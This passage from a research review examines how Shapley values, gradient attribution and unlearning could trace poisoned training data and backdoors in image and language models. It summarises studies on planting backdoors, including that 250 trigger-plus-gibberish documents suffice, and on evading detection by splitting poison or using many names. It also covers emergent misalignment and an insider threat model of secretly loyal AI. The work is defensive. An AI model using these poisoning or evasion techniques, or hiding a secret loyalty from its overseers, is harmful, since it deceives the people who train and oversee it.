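1. Link training examples that appear to be copies or close variants, using similarity or records of where they came from.
2. Treat each set of linked examples as one cluster, and replace it with a standard version that repetition can't inflate.
3. Compute Shapley values, or another semivalue, for the clusters.
4. Divide each cluster's score among the names that contributed to it.

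If a manipulation leaves the clusters and their standard versions unchanged, and the owner's names together keep the same share of each cluster, the owner's total stays exactly the same. With imperfect evidence, Burnat and Davidson prove that, provided they can match each of the owner's original clusters to one cluster after the manipulation, the total changes by at most

$$A + L + D + 2K\eta.$$

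Here $A$ is the effect of changes in the names' shares, $L$ is the value of variants that escape into new clusters, $D$ is the change in the scores of the matched clusters, $K$ is the number of clusters after the manipulation, and $\eta$ is the largest estimation error in any cluster's score. The bound can be very loose. With 100 clusters and an error of 0.01 in each score, the last term alone is 2, but the probability of an attack can't change by more than 1.

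A simulation of a market with eight data suppliers measured how much one supplier could multiply its total payment by manipulation. A value of 1 means the supplier gained nothing.

| Manipulation | Ordinary Shapley | Similar examples grouped | True owners known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three names, no copies | 1.60 | 1.61 | 1.00 |
| Exact copies under extra names | 1.74 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Near-copies under extra names | 1.74 | 0.96 | 0.96 |

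Grouping similar examples removed the gain from copying, but it didn't help when someone split their examples across several names without copying any, because the examples under different names don't resemble each other. Detecting such a split requires evidence about the account holders, such as shared payment details.

Grouping too readily is also harmful. With a looser similarity threshold, the method merged unrelated suppliers' data, and the gain from a plain split rose to 1.84. The right threshold depends on the data. On CIFAR-10 images, the method worked at thresholds of 0.90 and above, but on news articles it worked at 0.90 and below and failed at 0.95.

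### From inflated payment to hidden blame

*Adversarial Attacks on Data Attribution* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) measured how much manipulation can raise payments based on attribution scores. On image classification and text generation, one attack inflated payments by at least 200%. Another, which assumed no knowledge of the data distribution, inflated them by 185% to 643%. Crafted data can therefore change attribution scores substantially, but these results do not show that a poisoner could lower a score while keeping the attack working, or raise an innocent person's score.

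A poisoner will find it harder to lower the exact Shapley value of their data than to lower an estimate of it. If the attack depends on that data, some of the responsibility must fall on it, and the poisoner can only spread that responsibility over more examples or more people. An estimate based on gradients or similarity lacks this constraint because its errors can hide a real effect.

Burnat and Davidson's bound limits changes in both directions and holds for any utility, so in principle it also limits how much blame a contributor can shed by adding names. However, they state that poisoning is outside their method's scope. Their second step is unsuited to it because it replaces many copies with one. That makes sense when repetition adds no value, but a poisoning attack may depend on repetition. If 100 nearly identical stickered signs become one, the retrained model may never learn the backdoor,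 and the cluster that caused the attack would then score zero. An investigator should therefore group the names but keep all the copies in the training data.

Protection against inflated payments can even help a poisoner. In the example where all the names are needed, a contributor with $k$ names has a total Banzhaf value of $k/2^k$, which is 1/2 for one name, 3/8 for three and about 0.01 for ten. This discourages splitting in a market, but in an investigation it would let a poisoner use more names to stay below a fixed threshold. B's score falls even further, to 1/8 when A uses three names and about 0.001 when A uses ten, so the investigator would have to compare contributors with one another.

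Grouping by similarity can also put innocent people under suspicion. An honest contributor whose photographs closely resemble the poison may end up in the same cluster and receive part of its score. Burnat and Davidson point out that an investigator cannot tell from the submitted data alone whether two identical accounts have one owner or two. Blaming everyone in a cluster may therefore mean accusing the person whose photographs the attacker copied.

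## Can these methods explain a language model's misbehaviour?

Investigators can trace a language model's misbehaviour to its fine-tuning data when a distinct group of examples caused it. Selective unlearning and Shapley values that rely on retraining cannot yet be applied to pretraining data, which is far larger. Ranking the data also cannot explain misbehaviour that does not come from a small set of examples.

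### From labels to text

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Developers usually train it in stages. In pretraining, it learns to predict the next token across a huge collection of text, mostly from the web. In fine-tuning, it learns how to respond to requests from a much smaller set of examples.

The attack event $(x_a, y_a)$ is now a prompt and a response made up of tokens $r_1, \dots, r_m$, and its loss is a sum over those tokens:

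$$\ell(x_a, y_a) = -\sum_{i=1}^{m} \log p(r_i \mid x_a, r_1, \dots, r_{i-1}).$$

The probability of the whole response is a poor utility function. If the model gives each of 200 tokens a probability of 0.9, the whole response has a probability of about 7 in 10 billion. The loss is easier to work with, but it is calculated for one exact wording, while the investigator usually cares about any response that does the same harm. One alternative is to sample many responses and count the harmful ones, but this adds computation for every coalition. *Concept Influence* (Kowal and colleagues, 2026) instead attributes behaviours directly, with approximations that run more than 20 times faster than gradient-based methods.

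Forgetting also needs a new definition for language models. Shan and colleagues' image classifiers forget by learning to give every class the same probability. A language model that learned to give every token the same probability would write gibberish, which is the goal of one well-known attack.

### A backdoor from 250 documents

That attack comes from *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), a joint study by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. The researchers pretrained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, giving larger models proportionally more text, up to 260 billion tokens. They mixed in 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, each consisting of the start of an ordinary document, a trigger phrase and a run of randomly chosen tokens.

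Models of every size learned to write gibberish after the trigger when trained on 250 poisoned documents, but none did with 100. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. The largest model was trained on over 20 times more clean text than the smallest, but this made almost no difference to the attack's success.

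Souly and colleagues found the same pattern when they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. The attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when they increased the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000. They did not test whether a backdoor planted in pretraining survives the safety training that follows. In a separate experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German.

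These numbers make clustering difficult. If clean documents were about as long as the poisoned ones, the largest model's training set would contain about 155 million documents, and one in 620,000 would be poisoned. So few poisoned documents barely affect where k-means puts its centres, and the first splits would therefore follow larger differences such as subject or language. Even if every split halved the suspects and kept the poison together, narrowing them to 250 documents would take about 19 rounds. The fine-tuning objective covers the entire training set in every round, so each test could take about as much computation as pretraining.

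The method can work even when the poison is a small share of the data, as Shan and colleagues showed with five poisoned images among 50,000. It can fail when the poison is split between clusters. If 125 of the 250 documents fall into each cluster, forgetting either half may break the backdoor. Neither cluster then passes the test, and the investigator concludes that nobody poisoned the model. With 500 documents divided equally, the investigator could wrongly judge half the poison innocent, as in the earlier example with 100 stickered stop signs.

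The test of innocence is also less reliable here, because it works best when a larger poisoned share strengthens the attack. If only the number of poisoned documents matters, forgetting innocent text should leave the loss almost unchanged, and small random variations could decide the result. For the gibberish backdoor, the unlearning objective is misleading, because a model trained to give all tokens equal probability on the poisoned documents would still produce gibberish after the trigger.

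Shapley values are hard to compute for a language model because they require so much retraining. If the investigator takes the clean text as given, each of 250 interchangeable documents is responsible for 0.4% of the effect. The average marginal effect method would need about 109,000 pretraining runs, by the formula that Lin and colleagues used for 50 poisoned images. It would still need about 1,600 runs to score a million websites, five of them poisoned, instead of individual documents. Unlearning Shapley replaces each run with a round of forgetting, but it would also need an enormous number of rounds.

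### Shapley values from a single training run

In-Run Data Shapley, by Wang and colleagues, avoids the extra runs. It treats each update of the model as a separate game whose players are the examples in that update's batch.

Let $\theta_t$ be the parameters before update $t$, $\eta_t$ the learning rate, and $g_t(z)$ the gradient of the loss on example $z$. If only a coalition $S$ of the batch had taken part, the new parameters would have been

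$$\theta_{t+1}(S) = \theta_t - \eta_t \sum_{z \in S} g_t(z).$$

To trace an attack, let the coalition's utility be the amount by which this update lowers the loss on the attack event $a$:

$$U_t(S) = \ell(\theta_t; a) - \ell(\theta_{t+1}(S); a).$$

A single update changes the parameters very little, so a straight-line approximation to the loss is reasonable. With $g_t(a)$ as the gradient of the loss on the attack event, it gives

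$$U_t(S) \approx \eta_t \sum_{z \in S} \langle g_t(z), g_t(a) \rangle.$$

This utility is a plain sum over the members of $S$. Adding $z$ raises it by the same amount whichever examples are already there, so averaging over all orders changes nothing, and that amount is the Shapley value. By linearity, the investigator can add the values from all the updates that used $z$:

$$\phi(z) = \sum_{t:\, z \in \mathcal{B}_t} \eta_t\, \langle g_t(z), g_t(a) \rangle,$$

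where $\mathcal{B}_t$ is the batch at update $t$. As Wang and colleagues point out, this is the same as the original form of TracIn, the gradient similarity score described earlier. The four axioms hold, but for a simplified game in which examples never interact.

Computing the products takes little extra work. In a simple layer of a network, an example's gradient is the product of two lists of numbers, the layer's inputs $u$ and the error signals $v$ that training sends back to it. The inner product of two such gradients is

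$$\langle v u^{\top}, v' u'^{\top} \rangle = (u \cdot u')(v \cdot v').$$

For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, this replaces a comparison of almost 17 million numbers with two comparisons of 4,096 numbers each. Wang and colleagues' fastest version runs about as fast as ordinary training if there is enough memory.

### What the additive score leaves out

In the earlier game, where an attack needs any three of five poisoned examples, each example has a Shapley value of 1/5. Under an additive utility that assigned 1/5 to each example, three examples would produce 60% of the effect and five would produce all of it, but in the actual game three are enough for the full effect. The additive utility cannot represent this redundancy, and redundancy is the reason for using Shapley values.

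The second-order version of In-Run Data Shapley restores some of the interaction. It adds the curvature of the loss, given by the matrix $H_t$ of second derivatives of the loss on the attack event:

$$\phi_t(z) = \eta_t \langle g_t(z), g_t(a)\rangle - \frac{\eta_t^2}{2}\, g_t(z)^{\top} H_t \sum_{z' \in \mathcal{B}_t} g_t(z').$$

The factor of one half comes from splitting each pair's interaction equally between its two members. Suppose the first term is 0.10 for a poisoned document, and the interaction $\eta_t^2\, g^{\top} H_t\, g$ between two identical copies is 0.02. The document scores 0.09 if it is alone in its batch, but if the batch contains four copies, each scores 0.06. The first-order score would be 0.10 in both cases.

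However, copies share credit this way only if they are in the same batch. When 250 poisoned documents are scattered through a long pretraining run, most batches contain none and few contain more than one. Documents used earlier in training then get more credit, because they leave less loss for later ones to remove. If each copy removed a tenth of the remaining loss on the attack event, the first would score about 175 times as high as the fiftieth, even though their text was identical. An investigator who accused only the sources of the highest-scoring documents would mostly be accusing those whose documents were used earliest.

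### What In-Run Data Shapley found in a language model

Wang and colleagues tested their method by pretraining GPT-2, a small language model, on the Pile, a large public collection of text. About 16% of the training text received negative scores, meaning it made the model worse at predicting the validation text. Much of it was noise that earlier cleaning had missed. When they removed the negatively scored text and trained again, the model learned faster and performed better.

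They also compared validation passages that resembled a training passage to different degrees. The original passage accounted for a substantial part of the score even for a complete rewrite that kept only the topic. This could help an investigator when the attack event paraphrases the poisoned text, but innocent documents on the same subject could also score highly.

General text contributed most early in training, whatever the model was tested on, and text more relevant to the test contributed most later. Innocent data received similar credit in the small games, because a model has to learn the language before it can learn an attack. The language-model experiments show that the method can run at this scale, but they did not test whether it finds an attacker, because none of them involved planted poison.

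*Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence* (2024) points out that the method needs its validation data before training starts. This is a practical obstacle because an attack usually comes to light months later, and the owner doesn't know the trigger in advance. The investigator would have to repeat the training run or compare gradients at whatever checkpoints the owner saved.

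The formulas above also assume stochastic gradient descent. Most language models are trained with Adam, which rescales the update to each parameter using the history of its gradients, so an update is no longer a simple sum over the batch. *In-Run Data Shapley for Adam Optimizer* (2026) notes that the original method does not apply directly to Adam.

### Tracing harmful responses to fine-tuning data

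Fine-tuning sets are small enough to compute a gradient for every example. *Detecting and Filtering Unsafe Training Data via Data Attribution* (Pan, Shi and colleagues, 2025) does this with a method called DABUF. It compresses each gradient to 8,192 numbers, then scores each training example by the cosine of the angle between its gradient and the gradient of a set of unsafe texts.

They first tried to trace the model's harmful responses directly, but this works badly when responses are long. The gradient of a response is a sum over its tokens. In a 300-token response with 15 harmful tokens, 95% of the terms come from ordinary wording that the model also learns from thousands of harmless examples. The harmful tokens have stronger gradients, but the other tokens still dominate the sum.

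For long responses, Pan and colleagues therefore start from the training data. A safety classifier flags fewer than 200 suspicious examples out of more than 40,000, people check them, and DABUF searches for others with similar gradients. The investigator starts with confirmed poison rather than an attack event, so the method works only if the classifier flags some of the poison. Starting from known poison might be a weakness against subtle attacks, as it was when Li and colleagues used this approach to trace Witches' Brew.

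In the main tests, Pan and colleagues added 97 unsafe conversations from one source, or 65 from another, to 41,573 ordinary ones. They also added over 120 conversations in which the assistant responds safely to a harmful request, which makes the task harder because the prompts look like those in the unsafe conversations. They give the unsafe share as below 0.025%, but it is about 0.2% by their own counts.

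DABUF beat the best existing detectors by up to 7.5% on a combined measure of precision and recall, and retraining without the examples it flagged made the models safer. On gender bias, where the responses are short and DABUF could trace them directly, its advantage reached 44.1%. But the safety tests used only 20 or 30 prompts. Pan and colleagues also measured precision on the 100 highest-scoring examples, so precision could not exceed 65% when only 65 examples were unsafe.

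*DATE-LM* (2025), a benchmark for attribution methods, offers some independent support. In one setting, retraining without the 30 examples that a gradient method ranked highest improved safety more than retraining without the 30 that a safety classifier chose.

### Detecting and unlearning poisoned summaries

In *Detect, Unlearn, Restore*, Thota and Nilizadeh (June 2026) combined attribution with unlearning. They poisoned the fine-tuning data of nine models that summarise documents. Their attacks reversed the sentiment of a summary, added toxic language, changed a fact, or introduced a bias about a social group. None of the attacks used a trigger, so the models misbehaved on ordinary documents.

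The method has three steps:

1. Estimate each training example's influence on 1,000 clean validation documents, and keep the top 20%.
2. Check these candidates for signs of the four attacks, such as a positive document with a negative summary.
3. Make the model unlearn the flagged examples by gradient ascent.

With 10% of the data poisoned, Thota and Nilizadeh report precision between 86% and 96% and recall between 84% and 94%, depending on the model and the attack. The recall figures can't be right as described. The top 20% from the first step contained between 71% and 86% of the poison, and the second step only removes candidates, so recall can't be higher than the share of poison in that top 20%. For sentiment attacks on BART-Large, that share was 86%, but the reported recall is 93%.

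Unlearning removed the misbehaviour in 85.3% of cases on average, and the summaries' overlap with reference summaries hardly changed. This is surprisingly good for gradient ascent, which left Pawelczyk and colleagues' image classifier no better than guessing. It probably worked better here because Thota and Nilizadeh used a tenth of the original learning rate, took at most 50 steps, and returned to an earlier version of the model if the summaries got noticeably worse.

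In the main comparison, retraining was faster and worked better than the method, which is meant to save the computation that retraining requires. Retraining took 18 minutes and removed all the misbehaviour, while computing the influence scores took 14 minutes and unlearning took another 14. The method saves time with larger models, where each retraining takes several hours. The scores then take about three hours to compute, but this is done only once, and each round of unlearning takes about eight minutes.

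An attacker who knows about the first step can avoid it. When Thota and Nilizadeh spread the poison evenly across high, medium and low influence, recall fell from 90.4% to 73.8%. The second step has a similar weakness because it looks for only four known kinds of attack. The method also never replays an attack event after unlearning a group, so the unlearning repairs the model but provides no evidence about who was responsible.

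### When the cause is spread over harmless-looking data

In all of these tests, researchers plant a distinct set of bad examples. They have little choice because, as *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) observes, nobody knows the true causes of behaviour in real training data. But the results may provide little evidence about behaviour that nobody planted.

In *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, Rosser and Lee tested both cases on OLMo 3, a 7-billion-parameter model with public training data. In the planted case, they mixed 6,000 examples of reckless financial advice with 6,000 ordinary conversations. Fine-tuning on the mixture caused emergent misalignment, in which training on one narrow kind of bad example makes a model misbehave in unrelated conversations. They ranked the examples with several methods, removed the top 6,000 and retrained the model.

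| How they chose the 6,000 examples to remove | Bad advice among them | Misaligned responses after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| No removal | – | 18.7% |
| At random | 50.3% | 13.9% |
| Influence functions (EK-FAC) | 70.8% | 12.2% |
| Changes in internal activations | 67.6% | 6.1% |
| Probe trained on internal activations | 76.4% | 2.7% |
| Another language model reading the text | 97.3% | 0% |

Reading the data worked best here, because bad financial advice is easy to recognise. Influence functions found slightly more of it than the activation method did, but removing the examples they selected helped much less.

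In the second case, they fine-tuned OLMo 3 on about 25,000 ordinary examples and looked at seven habits, such as using bold type, presenting both sides of an issue, and telling users that their feelings are valid. Removing the 10% of examples that a method ranked as most responsible for a habit generally reduced the habit no more than removing 10% at random. For instance, filtering out a tenth of the data did not make the model tell users that their feelings are valid less often, even though fewer than 0.2% of the examples contained both "valid" and a word such as "feeling" or "concern". All the habits except refusing harmful requests also appeared to some degree after training on coding problems alone.

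Rosser and Lee suggest that the habits may come from faint cues spread over all the data, or that the model may have learned them before fine-tuning, as part of a general assistant character that almost any conversational data brings out. They lean towards the second explanation because an earlier stage of OLMo 3's training had already included similar material.

Shapley values would not help in either case. If any modest portion of 25,000 examples is enough to bring out a habit, each example's fair share is about 1/25,000, and the ranking is mostly noise. If the habit comes from an earlier stage, the investigator is searching the wrong dataset. The correct finding is that no particular example or contributor was responsible.

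The exception was that filtering did change how often the model refused harmful requests. *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026), from the interpretability company Goodfire, supports this. It examined a fault in OLMo 2 that nobody had planted. After training on pairs of accepted and rejected responses, the model complied with some harmful requests if they came with a formatting instruction, such as a word limit. The researchers measured how the model's internal activations differed between complying and refusing, and ranked the training pairs by how closely they matched that difference.

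In many of the top pairs, the accepted response was the harmful one. Removing 30,000 of the 378,000 pairs reduced harmful responses by 63%. The data came from 20 language models, and removing every pair that involved any of the four worst reduced harmful responses by 84%. Tracing misbehaviour to contributors rather than individual examples may therefore work better for language models too, although the second removal may also have taken out more data.

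Training examples can weaken a model's safety even when their content looks harmless to a reader. In *Follow the Gradient*, Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026) searched for such examples by comparing gradients from the last four blocks of the network, which let them process all 939,343 examples of a public fine-tuning set in about an hour on eight H100 GPUs. Training without the fifth of the data most aligned with unsafe responses reduced the success of an automated attack on the model's safeguards by up to 22%. The removed data included failed attempts to use software tools and arithmetic problems told as stories.

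A list of about 188,000 harmless-looking examples is useful for cleaning data, but it doesn't justify calling the people who wrote them attackers. Reddy and colleagues also tested how well the scores separate individual examples. Using a model that had become broadly misaligned after training on insecure code, they compared the insecure examples with similar secure ones. A random insecure example scored higher than a random secure one 86.5% of the time with one model and 60.4% with another, where guessing would give 50%. A rate of 60.4% is far too low to justify blaming any single example.

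### Redundant causes in bad advice

Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, measured redundancy directly. They fine-tuned OLMo 3 on 5,900 examples of bad career advice, after which about 45% of its responses to unrelated questions were misaligned. They then retrained the model 12 times for each set of examples they removed or kept.

Removing a random 20% of the advice made almost no difference. Removing the 20% with the highest influence scores lowered the rate only to about 40%, and removing the 20% with the lowest raised it to almost 55%. Training on just 5% of the examples, about 295, produced roughly the full effect. The scores are therefore informative, but very many different subsets could have caused the misbehaviour. As with duplicated backdoors in images, an investigator who removes one contributor's advice and sees no change has learned very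 little.

Paulo and colleagues also found that influence scores from one model worked less well for filtering another model's data. This matters to an investigator who hopes to save computation by tracing the attack in a smaller stand-in model.

A convincing attribution can still fail a causal test. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) traced misaligned behaviour to web documents about villains and domination, but fine-tuning on those documents did not cause the misalignment. Fine-tuning on question-and-answer pairs that a language model wrote from the same content did cause it, so the format or the machine-written style seems to matter as well as the subject.

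In subliminal learning, a "teacher" model with some trait, such as a favourite colour, generates unrelated data, such as sequences of numbers, and a "student" model trained on that data picks up the trait. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that the student sometimes acquires a related trait more strongly than the teacher's own. Shan and colleagues advise asking a person to confirm a suspicious example, but that would not work with a list of numbers, because its content gives no clue to the trait. A record of which model produced the numbers could still identify the source.

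### Records of the training data

Selective unlearning and Shapley values can assign responsibility only to data that the investigator has. *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (January 2026), from the research organisation Forethought, argues for recording all training data in a way that nobody can tamper with. Forethought calls the paper a rough note and says it is less confident in the conclusions than usual.

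The note is about attackers who give an advanced model a secret loyalty, so that it works for one person or group while appearing normal. The attacker might be a foreign state, an employee of the AI company, or another AI system. An attacker with access to the company's computers may not need to get poisoned data past a filter, because they could add data that never appears in the official dataset.

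Forethought compares three levels of security. In Plan A, a company prevents anyone from replacing a deployed model, audits its models for hidden behaviour, and keeps a tamper-proof record of all the training data. Plan B leaves out the record. Plan C has only the audits, and Forethought suspects that leading companies are at this level now. It expects Plan B to be inadequate in the long run, since a hidden password can trigger behaviour that auditors never see. Companies may need to start building the record-keeping system well before such attacks become possible. Forethought gives this as one reason to do the research early.

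Both methods can mislead if the record of the training data is incomplete. Suppose an insider secretly adds 250 poisoned documents during training. An investigator using selective unlearning would fine-tune the model on recorded data, which contain none of the poison. If the backdoor survives every test, the investigator concludes that none of the recorded data caused it. If the fine-tuning happens to weaken the backdoor each time, the investigator concludes that nobody poisoned the model. Shapley values based on retraining would add up to almost zero, because a model trained on the recorded data wouldn't have the backdoor.

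If retraining on everything in the record reproduces the model's ordinary behaviour but not the attack, something outside the record probably caused the attack. This comparison requires a trustworthy record, and the owner of a large model may be unable to afford the retraining.

Storing the text is the easier part of keeping a useful training record. At four bytes per token, the 260 billion tokens for Souly and colleagues' largest model take up about one terabyte. The record would also need the source of each document, the order in which the documents were used and checkpoints from during training, since In-Run Data Shapley depends on the exact sequence of updates. It would have to cover every stage of training, because a fault that appears after fine-tuning may have been caused by an earlier stage.

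Forethought also considers an attacker who obtains a partly trained model and uses it to design innocent-looking data that push the parameters towards a secret loyalty. A record would contain these data, but a person reading them would see nothing wrong. The note therefore suggests extra caution with data created midway through training, and using them only if the company has tracked and checked their origin.
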